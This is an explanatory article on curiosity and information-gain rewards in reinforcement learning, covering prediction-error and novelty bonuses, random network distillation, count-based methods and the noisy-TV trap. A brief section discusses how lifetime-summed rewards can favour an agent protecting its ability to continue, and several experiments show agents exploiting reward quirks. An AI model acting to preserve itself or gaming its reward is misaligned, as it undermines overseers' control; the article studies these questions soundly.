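# Curiosity and information-gain rewards in reinforcement learning, and whether they make agents

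## What is a curiosity reward, and what would count as agent behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. In most applications, an engineer decides what earns the reward, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot walks. The system computes a curiosity reward from its own experience. This reward is high when the system encounters something it failed to predict, or when an observation improves its knowledge of how its surroundings work. Researchers have built such rewards since about 1990, at first for toy worlds with a handful of situations and later for video games and simulated robots. Some researchers add them to a task reward so that the system explores more, while others remove the task reward and observe what the system does.

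### A robot in a maze

In a simple example, a small robot moves around a grid of squares with a few walls. The *state* describes the robot's situation at a given moment, which here is just the square it occupies. The robot has four *actions*: moving up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. After every move the robot receives a *reward*, a single number that is zero almost everywhere in this maze. There are two exits, and reaching either one ends the run. The near exit is two moves from the start and gives a reward of 2, while the far exit is six moves away and gives a reward of 10.

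The learning algorithm tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the near exit is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the far exit is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the best policy is to walk past the near exit to the far one. With γ = 0.5, the near exit is better, because it is worth 1 and the far exit only about 0.3. The *horizon*, which is the number of steps over which the algorithm counts rewards, has a similar but more abrupt effect, since a horizon of five moves makes the far exit worth nothing.

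So how far ahead a trained system looks depends partly on numbers that an engineer set. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that maximising the return can require a system to give up short-term reward for more reward later, but the maze shows that this holds only if γ and the horizon allow it. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, calls discounting a distortion of the real rewards and would avoid it where possible.

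A robot with only a policy reacts to the square it is on. If it also has a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of actions, it can try out a route in the model before moving. Most curiosity rewards also need a world model, because they measure the model's errors or improvement.

### Where the reward comes from

An *extrinsic reward* is one that the task supplies, like the reward at the maze's exits. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the system computes from its own experience or model. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) classifies a reward as intrinsic if it uses only what the system observes during its lifetime and no hidden facts about the environment. In the maze, a point for every square whose contents the world model got wrong would be an intrinsic reward.

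Barto describes a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic rewards, rather than a sharp line between them. He argues that the "agent" in reinforcement learning is only the learning component, and that in an animal every reward signal arises inside the body, including the one that follows a pat on the head. For engineered systems, a rough check usually works. If the designer changed the scoring but not the maze, the extrinsic reward would change and the intrinsic one would not.

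The formula for the return is the same whether r stands for game points or prediction error, so the same learning algorithm can maximise a discounted sum of either kind of reward. Barto traces this point to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, which needed no separate mechanism for curiosity.

Whether the intrinsic reward stands alone does matter. An *exploration bonus* is added to the task reward. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016), for example, gives the system r + ηb, where r is the task reward, b is a curiosity term and η is a weight that sets how strongly the system is driven to explore. In the maze, such a bonus could lead the robot to the far exit for the first time, after which the 10 points would be enough to bring it back. If the robot then made long and careful plans, nobody could tell from its behaviour alone whether curiosity or the exit reward had produced them.

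A clean test of whether curiosity rewards make agents requires a system with no other reward. Such a system has an *epistemic objective*, one defined entirely by what it predicts, believes or learns. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the score from their games and also the signal that marks the end of a game, since that signal can leak information about the task. They note that in the Atari game Breakout, rewarding a system for every moment it stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

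### An unexplored room and a fair die

Suppose the maze has a room that the robot has never entered. The robot's model assigns a 50% chance that the room holds a battery charger, and one look inside would settle the question. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and can be removed by more experience. Suppose also that a machine in a nearby corridor rolls a fair die and displays the result. Even after ten thousand rolls, the robot can do no better than assign each face a one-in-six chance on the next roll. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which remains however much experience the robot gets because it comes from randomness in the environment.

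A poorly designed reward treats the two alike. One common measure of surprise is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. Looking into the room yields 1 bit of surprisal on the first visit and none afterwards, assuming the charger stays put. Every roll of the die yields log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A robot rewarded for surprisal would therefore maximize its reward by staying in front of the die. This is known as the noisy-TV problem. Under a reward for *information gain*, which is how far an observation changes the system's beliefs, the robot is still rewarded for its first look into the room, but not for watching a die it already knows to be fair.

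Many cases mix the two. Each roll of a loaded die of unknown bias is random, but the rolls slowly reveal the odds, so there is less and less left to learn. Schmidhuber's 2010 overview gives a sharper contrast, a world where each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box emits white noise. A system rewarded for improving its model needs only the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. It can apply that policy to boxes it has never seen, so a reward for learning can steer a system towards places where it has not yet learned anything.

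### Origins

Scoring an experiment by how much people learn from it began in statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory and the experimenter's prior probabilities, and applied it where the object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A planned experiment's score is the average size of the change in the experimenter's beliefs across the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is. Statisticians now call this average the *expected information gain*, and they measure each change as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lindley did not derive the score from decision theory. According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Bernardo gave it a decision-theoretic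 justification in 1979, which made a gain in knowledge a utility that a decision-maker could maximise like any other.

A statistician can pick an experiment from a list, but a robot has to travel to it, and reinforcement learning provided a way to learn how. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. An earlier design of his had rewarded the controller for its model's errors, and he saw that in a partly random world this would keep the controller at whatever was inherently unpredictable. The new design rewarded changes in the reliability of the predictions, in addition to any external reward. In a world of 100 states, its model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in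 Non-Deterministic Environments*, then made information gain the only reward. Their smallest world had ten states, nine of them fully predictable and the tenth random with odds the system did not know. The system learned to head for the tenth state from everywhere else. Random search had the better model up to 8,192 steps, and it took until 262,144 steps for the curious system's remaining error to fall to about a third of random search's. Storck and colleagues defined three measures of gain, one of them based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but they printed results only for the other two and compared their method with nothing stronger than random exploration.

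### Four marks of agent behaviour

A system with no task goals, such as winning a game or earning money, still chooses its own experiments, and these take time, access and working equipment. If it maximises a long sum of future learning, it may have the same use for those things as a system that maximises a long sum of points. Theorems and arguments about ideal learners can address whether the objective favours this behaviour, but experiments are needed to find out whether learned systems really come to behave this way.

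Barto and Schmidhuber, two founders of the field, disagreed about how knowledge relates to control. Barto holds that prediction is useful only because it helps an organism control its surroundings. He attributes to Schmidhuber the reverse view, that control results from behaviour directed at better predictions, and in 2012 he left the dispute open. If Schmidhuber is right, a system rewarded only for gaining knowledge should also gain a good deal of control.

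The reinforcement-learning literature calls every learner an agent, including one that looks up its moves in a table. Four observable behaviours can serve as a working test for agents in a stronger sense: accepting a loss now for a later gain, continuing over long periods and resuming after an interruption, making lasting changes to the surroundings, and protecting the ability to continue. These test only what a system does, so a system could show all four without settling whether it wants anything. Barto remarks that standard reinforcement learning does not refer to any feeling of pleasantness that goes with reward.

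Waiting for a reward counts as accepting a loss only if the system gives up other reward in the meantime. In the ten-state world of Storck and colleagues, the system might make nine moves in a row without reward before it reached the random state, but it gave up nothing by going because no reward was available along the way. A maze robot would meet the test if it left a half-explored room, where every look still brought a little reward, and crossed a long, familiar corridor to reach a place where it could learn much more.

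One could test persistence by carrying the robot back to the start halfway through its survey of the maze and seeing whether it returns to the unfinished part. Returning is only weak evidence, because a fixed rule that sends the robot the same way from the same square would have the same effect. The evidence is stronger if someone blocks the old route before the robot sets off again and it finds another.

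Lasting changes to the environment need similar caution, because anything that moves leaves tracks. A change would count as agent behaviour if it outlasts the action and makes later learning easier, and if the robot makes it more often when it helps than when it does not. For example, the robot might wedge a door open so that it can come back.

Protecting the ability to continue is the mark of agent behaviour most obviously relevant to safety, and ordinary task rewards already produce it. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto describe a robot rewarded for collecting cans. Searching finds more cans but drains the battery, and the robot is penalised if it runs flat and needs a rescue. A good policy therefore includes trips to the charger, even though recharging collects no cans. Schmidhuber made the corresponding point about ideal learners in 2010. A utility that sums reward over the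 remaining lifespan implicitly accounts for the possibility of extending that lifespan, and in his theory the reward may be purely intrinsic.

It is also easy to read too much into such behaviour in trained systems. Burda and colleagues found that their curious systems avoided dying in video games. They attribute this to the fact that death sent the system back to the opening scene, which it could already predict well. The reward treats death like any other transition, so the system avoids it only if what follows is easy to predict. By the same logic, if each death led to an unfamiliar level, the same reward would favour dying.

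## How does rewarding prediction error make an agent explore?

A world model makes its largest errors where it has had little training, mostly in places the system has rarely visited. If every error produces a reward, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm will learn to go to those places. As the model trains on what the system finds there, its errors shrink, and the largest rewards shift to other places. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers got curiosity rewards to work on video-game images, mainly by changing what the model has to predict.

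### One turn of the loop

Suppose the maze robot has a camera. An *encoder*, written φ, turns each image x into a shorter list of numbers, the image's *features*. Each step t then runs as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image xₜ into features φ(xₜ).
2. The policy picks an action aₜ, such as a move to the right.
3. The world model predicts the next image's features from the current features and the action.
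4. The robot moves, and the encoder turns the new image into φ(xₜ₊₁).
5. The system compares the prediction with the new features and takes the gap as its reward rₜ.
6. The world model trains to make this gap smaller, while the policy trains to make the sum of future gaps larger.

The policy therefore maximises the same prediction error that the model minimises. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) writes both objectives as one formula.

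In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues defined the gap as surprisal:

rₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the features that then appeared. But their network outputs a single guess, f(xₜ, aₜ), and no probabilities. They therefore treated the guess as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width σ. The logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance, so the surprisal becomes the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Neither number changes which transitions earn more than others, and dropping both leaves the reward they used:

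rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Familiar places lose their reward as the model learns to predict them. Suppose a corridor always leads to the same room, and each visit halves the model's error there. The squared error falls to a quarter each time, so the reward goes from 1 to 0.25 to about 0.06. Even if the robot could repeat the visit on every move, the rewards after the first visit would add up to only about 0.32 with γ = 0.9. A new corridor that yields a reward of 1 on the sixth move is worth 0.59 after discounting, so leaving is the better policy.

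This assumes that the robot already knows about the new corridor. In these methods the policy learns only from rewards already received, so it can head for an unseen corridor only if that corridor resembles others that earned a reward before. By the time the policy has learned the way to a surprising place, the model has also started to learn the place, so the reward there is shrinking. The reward can still be useful while it lasts. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes such short-lived rewards as stepping-stones to new states nearby.

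Shrinking rewards also make training unstable. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues divided each reward by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of rewards varied. This kept the rewards on a similar scale while the errors fell. They also typically ran 128 copies of a game in parallel, because larger batches of experience made learning much steadier.

### Why raw pixels work badly

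If the encoder does nothing, the model has to predict every pixel. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a camera facing leaves that move in a breeze. Each leaf's position in the next image is very hard to predict, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves have no effect on it. Squared error over pixels also weights every pixel equally, so a key that fills twenty pixels adds far less to the error than a flickering background that fills thousands, although the key may open a door.

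Burda and colleagues say that good features should be *compact*, *sufficient* and *stable*. Compact features are few in number and leave out irrelevant detail. Features should be sufficient because the system gets no reward for discovering something they do not record. They should be stable because the reward already changes as the model learns. If the encoder changes too, a familiar room can produce new errors only because its features have changed.

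No encoder in their comparison clearly has all three properties:

| Features | Where they come from | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | The image itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | A network with random weights that never change | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder features | A network that compresses images so that a second network can rebuild them | Yes | Yes | No |
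| Inverse-dynamics features | A network that helps to guess the action from two successive observations | Yes | Maybe | No |

Autoencoder features have a further weakness. Rebuilding an image means rebuilding its noise as well, so the features may still contain the leaves.

### Features learned by guessing the action

Pathak and colleagues introduced inverse-dynamics features for curiosity in their *intrinsic curiosity module*. A network receives the features of two successive images and predicts which action the system took between them. Turning left shifts the walls to the right in the image, so the encoder has to record where the walls are. The leaves move in the same way whatever the system does, so they don't help predict the action, and training does not push the encoder to keep them.

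A second network, the forward model, predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its squared error is the reward. Both networks train together, with a weight of 0.8 on predicting the action and 0.2 on predicting the features. Predicting the action is necessary because an encoder trained only for predictability could output the same numbers for every image, in which case the forward model would never be wrong and the agent would never receive this reward.

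The module does not fully do what Pathak and colleagues intended. They wanted the features to include both the things the system controls and the things it cannot control but that affect it, such as a car with another driver. Training the encoder to guess the action only guarantees that the features include what the system controls. If a switch opens a door a minute later, seeing the door open does not help to guess the action the system has just taken, so the encoder may leave the door out. Burda and colleagues mark these features as only "maybe" sufficient for this reason.

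Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room map from the shooter game Doom, where the only task reward was a point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, the learning algorithm failed without a curiosity reward and succeeded with one based on either pixel prediction errors or the module. From 350 steps away, only the module succeeded, in 66% of runs. In another 270-step test, they replaced 40% of the image with white noise, and the module still reached a perfect score while the pixel version did much worse. These results come from three runs per method.

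Their most useful control replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from several distributions, and none of the systems found the vest. A fluctuating extra reward is therefore not enough, and it matters which transitions earn it.

Burda and colleagues compared the four kinds of features with no task reward, using the game score only for evaluation. The score is a rough measure of exploration, since a system can explore well without earning points. Pixels did badly in every environment they compared, and autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features. Systems with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, against 70% for random features. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in only 55% of the games.

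An untrained network thus did nearly as well as one trained for the purpose. Burda and colleagues attribute this to the stability of random features and to the simple graphics of Atari games, about which they keep enough information. When agents trained on one daytime level of Super Mario Bros. moved to another, both kinds of features helped, but only the learned inverse-dynamics features helped on a night level with different colours. This test covered only two pairs of levels, so it is weak evidence that learned features generalise better.

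### Predicting a random network

If random features are good enough, one can simplify further by not predicting the future. *Random network distillation*, which Burda and colleagues introduced later in 2018, gives two networks the same observation. The *target network* has fixed random weights. The *predictor network* trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations the system has collected. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs for the newest observation.

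The target's output has no meaning, but it gives the predictor something to learn separately for each kind of observation. The predictor's error is smaller on images like those in its training data than on unfamiliar ones, so the error indicates novelty. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on handwritten digits, using a mixture of zeros and one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit grew. The test also showed that ordinary training did not teach the predictor to copy the target perfectly for every possible image, which is possible in principle and would leave nothing to count as new.

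Burda and colleagues name four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first indicates novelty. Making the target deterministic removes the second. The fair die in the maze, for example, shows only six images, each with a fixed answer, so the reward is gone once the predictor has learned all six. The two networks can share the same design, so the predictor can also represent the target. However, a screen that shows new static at every step keeps producing unfamiliar images, and Jarrett and colleagues note that a system can still get stuck there.

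In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the error in idealised networks of infinite width. They proved that if the networks have K outputs, half the squared error, averaged over those outputs, has the same distribution as the variance among the predictions of K + 1 networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. This variance, called ensemble disagreement, is a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The proof does not cover ordinary networks, whose internal features change during training.

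The result gives the method a better foundation than its arbitrary target suggests, but the uncertainty is about a function of single observations. Neither network receives the action, so the predictor may have a low error on a picture of a lever without encoding anything about what the lever does. The agent therefore cannot use the predictor as a world model to test a route before taking it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

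The best-known test of random network distillation is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms with deadly obstacles, and its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues added the novelty reward to the game score, and their agent reached a mean score of 8,152. The same learning algorithm without a bonus reached 2,497, the best earlier result they list was 3,700, and an average human player scores 4,753. With a forward model's error as the bonus, the score was only 400, in part because that system exploited randomness in the controls. In one longer run with random network distillation, the agent visited all 24 rooms, completed the level once and scored 17,500.

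The benefit varied across five other Atari games with rare rewards. The bonus helped a lot in Private Eye and Venture, but little or not at all in Gravitar and Solaris. In Pitfall!, the system found no positive reward with or without the bonus.

Part of the gain came from treating the two rewards differently. The system estimated future points and future novelty separately, then added the estimates. The points estimate counted only points earned before "game over", because otherwise the system could collect an early reward, lose on purpose and repeat. The novelty estimate also counted discoveries in later games. A player who fails a risky jump towards a secret room loses only the time it takes to get back, and can still make discoveries afterwards.

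In the best-performing system, the novelty estimate also had a shorter horizon than the points estimate. With the discount factor of 0.99 used for novelty, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, while with the 0.999 used for points it keeps about 90%. Raising the novelty factor to 0.999 made the combined system worse, though the agent found more rooms with that setting when novelty was the only reward.

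The level has six locked doors but only four keys, each of which opens any one door and is then used up. The final room is behind two of these doors, so the system has to save keys for them by passing two easier doors that would give it points at once. It managed this only rarely and by luck. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus works for local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for decisions that must be coordinated over long periods.

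They also noticed that once the system had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such moments stay rare in its experience because they are hard to reach. A novelty reward can therefore lead an agent to seek out dangerous situations as long as they are unusual.

### Counting visits

A simpler way to reward novelty is to count visits. In the maze, the system can record how often it has visited each square and add a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This fails in a video game because almost every image appears only once.

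*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) solved this with a *pseudo-count*. A density model, trained on all images so far, gives the current image a probability ρ. After training on this image once more, it gives probability ρ′. A large rise means the model had trained on few similar images. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives an approximation of the pseudo-count equivalent to 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1). If the probability rises from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is 2 and the bonus is about 0.71. If it rises only from 2% to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is 20 and the bonus is about 0.22.

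The pseudo-count method set the earlier record of 3,700 points in Montezuma's Revenge and explored 15 rooms. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) then used a neural network as the density model. Other researchers grouped similar states and counted visits to each group.

Count-based bonuses reward rare observations whether or not they contain useful evidence. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a machine with an alarm that may never ring. At the start, a system can either learn whether the alarm will ever ring or switch on a display of random digits and colours whose odds it already knows. Over 64 or more steps, every policy that maximises the paper's pseudo-count bonus chooses the display, and the surprisal reward leads to the same choice at every discount factor below 1. The theorem is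 about ideal policies, so it holds however well the learning algorithm works.

### Use since 2025

Researchers have since improved on these methods. BYOL-Explore also uses prediction error but learns its features differently, and Jarrett and colleagues describe it as superhuman on Atari games that are hard to explore. The older methods are still the usual baselines. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) and *CIG* (2026) both include the curiosity module and random network distillation among their baselines. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for groups of agents, includes random network distillation as its representative exploration method.

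Newer rewards also reuse parts of earlier methods. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies E3B and NovelD, two bonuses that reward novelty within a single episode. E3B takes its features from an inverse-dynamics encoder but measures how much they differ from earlier features in the episode. NovelD rewards an increase in random network distillation error from one state to the next. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) keeps the basic mechanism of random network distillation but uses several random networks instead of one.

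Researchers have also applied all three kinds of bonus to language models, where the "state" is text and the features come from the model's internal activations. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the error of a curiosity module that predicts the next state's features. *CDE* (2025) sorts whole responses into buckets and adds a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the bucket's count. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies random network distillation to small models trained on mathematics problems. In its preliminary experiments, features from several intermediate layers gave a cleaner novelty signal than features from the last layer alone.

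## Why does a noisy television trap curious agents, and what prevents it?

Some agents are rewarded for their world model's prediction error. When such an agent watches a source of randomness, usually illustrated by a television that shows random channels, the model's errors stop shrinking once it has learned how likely each outcome is, so the agent can stay there and collect reward indefinitely.

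### Sixteen channels and a corridor

Suppose the maze robot finds a television with 16 channels and a button that switches to any of them with equal probability. An accurate model assigns each channel a probability of 1/16, so every press yields log₂ 16 = 4 bits of surprisal, no matter how many times the robot has already pressed the button.

Nearby is a corridor that always ends at the same picture. At first the model considers 16 pictures equally likely, so the first visit also yields 4 bits. If the model learns by counting, then after n visits it gives the right picture a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 16), and the surprisal falls:

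| Visit or press | Corridor | Television |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.00 bits | 4 bits |
| 2nd | 3.09 bits | 4 bits |
| 5th | 2.00 bits | 4 bits |
| 15th | 1.00 bit | 4 bits |
| 100th | 0.20 bits | 4 bits |
| Total for the first 100 | 61 bits | 400 bits |

The robot also loses reward by leaving the television to look for something new. With γ = 0.9, it gives up about 16 bits of discounted reward by making five moves through familiar squares. A discovery on the sixth move would have to yield about 32 bits to make up for the loss, even if the robot could then keep earning 4 bits a move. A robot with a camera could make such a discovery, since an unfamiliar room changes thousands of pixels at once. How strongly a television attracts an agent therefore depends on how unpredictable it is compared with everything else within reach.

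The same argument applies to any random transition. Burda and colleagues note that a perfect model's expected surprisal equals the entropy of the transition, the average surprisal that its randomness makes unavoidable. The agent will therefore look for the transitions with the highest entropy.

### A television in a nine-room maze

Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in their video games, so they built a simulated maze of nine rooms with the Unity game engine to produce it. The agent started in the first room and received a task reward of 1 only when it reached the ninth and farthest room. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing.

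The learning algorithm found the goal in none of the trials without a curiosity reward. When a curiosity reward was added, using either random features or inverse-dynamics features, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features. But in some runs that went on long enough, the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently.

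The experiment does not show why those runs recovered. Perhaps the agent occasionally stumbled on the goal, and the task reward then gave it a reason to return. An agent with only a curiosity reward could not recover this way, so the partial recovery gives little reason to expect that such an agent would escape.

### Noise that is always present and noise the agent triggers

Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on (state noise) from one the agent controls with a remote (action-triggered noise). The distinction matters most for inverse-dynamics features, which come from training an encoder to help guess the agent's action from two successive images.

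The encoder can leave out static that changes regardless of what the robot does, just as it can leave out the moving leaves, because neither helps identify which action the robot took.

If the robot has a remote control, a change from channel 3 to channel 11 shows that it pressed the button. The encoder sees one image at a time, so its features must distinguish the channels, even though the same training removes moving leaves from the features. The forward model then has to predict the next channel, which it can't do.

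Noise that is always present can still stop an agent from exploring in practice. *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* describes a maze test with a television whose 21 × 21 image changed at every step, independently of the agent's actions. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity stopped exploring when it had to learn from scratch. Training does not force the encoder to discard the static, even though the static is not needed to predict the agent's actions.

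### When the world only looks random

Even a non-random environment can trap an agent. Burda and colleagues add that other lasting sources of prediction error, such as a weak model or hidden information, can cause the same problem.

Suppose the television steps through its channels in a fixed, irregular order that repeats after 10,000 presses. A model with enough memory could learn the order, after which a press would yield no surprisal. A robot whose model receives only the current picture would still predict the next channel about as poorly as if the order were random.

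In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite on pursuing police cars. Each time the car leaves a maze and enters again, the banks reappear in unpredictable places. An agent whose only reward was inverse-dynamics curiosity learned to keep driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions.

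The agent's score rose because banks sometimes reappeared right on top of its car, while the share of the maze it covered per episode fell sharply. Judging exploration by score, as many papers in this field do, would have wrongly suggested that the agent was exploring more.

### Subtracting the estimated noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues try to separate the two sources of error inside the reward. Their model has two outputs for every pixel of the next image. One is a guess ŝ at the pixel's value, and the other is a variance σ̂², an estimate of the squared error that randomness will cause. The reward is the average over all pixels of

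(s − ŝ)² − ησ̂²

where s is the pixel's actual value and η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract.

Without a penalty on high variance, the network could shrink the loss from every error by estimating high variance everywhere. The training loss is therefore e/(2v) + (λ/2) log v, where e is the squared error and v is the estimated variance. A larger v reduces the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error.

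Suppose a pixel on the television varies around its mean with a variance of 1. The best guess is the mean, which gives an average squared error of 1, and the variance estimate v also settles at 1. With η = 1, the average reward is 1 − 1 = 0. In a new corridor, the error is at first larger than v, provided the network has not already learned to expect noise there, so the robot receives a reward until the model has learned the corridor.

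The method did well in its first tests. In one, the network had to predict the second of two handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, but the corrected reward became equal for both kinds of pair. In small grid worlds with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. With this noise, the agent with the ordinary reward visited far fewer states, while the agent with the corrected reward was almost unaffected.

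Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested agents without task reward in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, adding an action that replaced the next frame with photographs. The photographs distracted agents that used inverse-dynamics features or random network distillation, and the corrected agent did better than both. Without the photographs, both older methods beat the corrected agent, which worked directly on pixels.

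The method's success may come partly from subtracting too much. In the two games, η was 2, so a pixel of pure noise with a correct variance estimate of 1 yields 1 − 2 = −1. This gave the agent a reason to avoid noise rather than just ignore it. In the grid worlds, λ was 0.1, for which the loss above is lowest when v is ten times the average squared error, and any negative reward counted as zero.

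Subtracting too much can remove real ignorance from the reward along with the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that nothing guarantees a clean separation, and that variance estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, which an exploring agent meets all the time. If a model is too weak to learn a complicated corridor, it will also count its remaining error as noise, and the agent will leave a place from which a better model could have learned.

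They also applied the correction to inverse-dynamics features in Bank Heist. The car covered more of the maze and scored badly.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues start with an example in which someone bets that a hidden die shows a six and loses. The bettor could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which explains it. Someone who did not know the rules could not make this inference, and more bets might teach them something. So an outcome suggests there is more to learn when it doesn't make sense afterwards, regardless of whether anyone could have predicted it.

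In this method, a network called the generator takes the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers z that should represent whatever was random in the transition. A second network, the reconstructor, must reproduce the outcome from the situation, the action and z. The reconstructor's squared error is one part of the reward.

For the 16-channel television, z can record that the random draw was 11. The reconstructor can then predict the picture, so its error falls to zero and pressing the button no longer gives any reward.

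However, if z were a complete copy of the outcome, the reconstructor would never be wrong, and no place would be worth exploring. The method therefore adds a penalty when z depends on the situation or the action. Channel 11 is equally likely to come up wherever the robot is, so z can record the channel without a penalty. But what lies at the end of a corridor depends on which corridor the robot has entered, so including it in z incurs one. The agent's reward includes this penalty as well as the reconstructor's error, so a learnable corridor stays rewarding until the reconstructor can predict what lies at the end without getting that information from z.

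To estimate the penalty, a third network learns to pick out the z that belongs to a given situation and action from a batch of others. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the full reward falls to zero once learning is complete, even in a random world, assuming the networks can represent the true dynamics and the true randomness. The penalty estimate becomes exact only as the batch size goes to infinity. With finite batches it tends to be too low, so z may carry some predictable information and hide things that the agent could still learn.

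They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity system that learns its own features, and tested the system with and without it in a maze, using only the intrinsic reward. The agent had to get past four blocks and could see only the 5 × 5 grid of squares around it.

- When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the second. The hindsight version explored the whole maze, and so did random network distillation.
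- When a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, only the hindsight version explored as well as before, although it took slightly longer.
- When the pixels appeared only after the agent chose to do nothing, BYOL-Explore chose to do nothing endlessly. Random network distillation also suffered greatly, and the hindsight version did as well as in the maze without noise.

These are averages of three runs. In Montezuma's Revenge, Jarrett and colleagues used *sticky actions*, a standard way to add randomness to Atari games. The game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. With intrinsic reward alone, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress with sticky actions, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions the two did equally well, so the protection against noise did not visibly reduce performance there.

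Their Bank Heist result is harder to interpret. The hindsight version scored far higher than BYOL-Explore, and Jarrett and colleagues treat the score as a measure of exploration. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found that the trapped agent outscored the better explorer in this game. Without a count of the places each car visited, we can't tell from the higher score whether the agent escaped the trap. The Montezuma's Revenge result is better evidence because the measure was the number of rooms found.

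Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, also reward the agent for errors in reconstructing an outcome. Their network takes the action and the features of the next image, produces a short code, adds noise to it, and rebuilds the features from the noisy code. They expected noise that flips back and forth between steps to work best near a television, and noise that drifts slowly to work best where task rewards are rare. To follow this advice, a designer must know beforehand whether the environment contains a television.

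### Rewarding progress

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvements in its model instead of for the model's prediction errors. An agent watching a noisy television keeps making large errors, but its model doesn't improve, so it earns no reward. *Learning Progress Monitoring*, a method from Hou and colleagues, applies this idea to neural networks that process images.

The method uses a dynamics model and an error model. The dynamics model predicts the next observation and receives regular updates. After each step, the system calculates the logarithm of the dynamics model's mean squared error. The error model, trained on a queue of recent errors, estimates what this logarithm would have been before the latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the actual value.

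If an update reduces the squared error in a corridor from 1 to 0.25, the reward is ln 1 − ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At the television, the error is the same before and after the update, so the reward averages zero. The logarithm makes the reward depend only on the proportion by which the error falls. A drop from 0.01 to 0.0025 therefore also gives a reward of 1.39, and the agent may spend as much effort refining a nearly perfect prediction as correcting a bad one.

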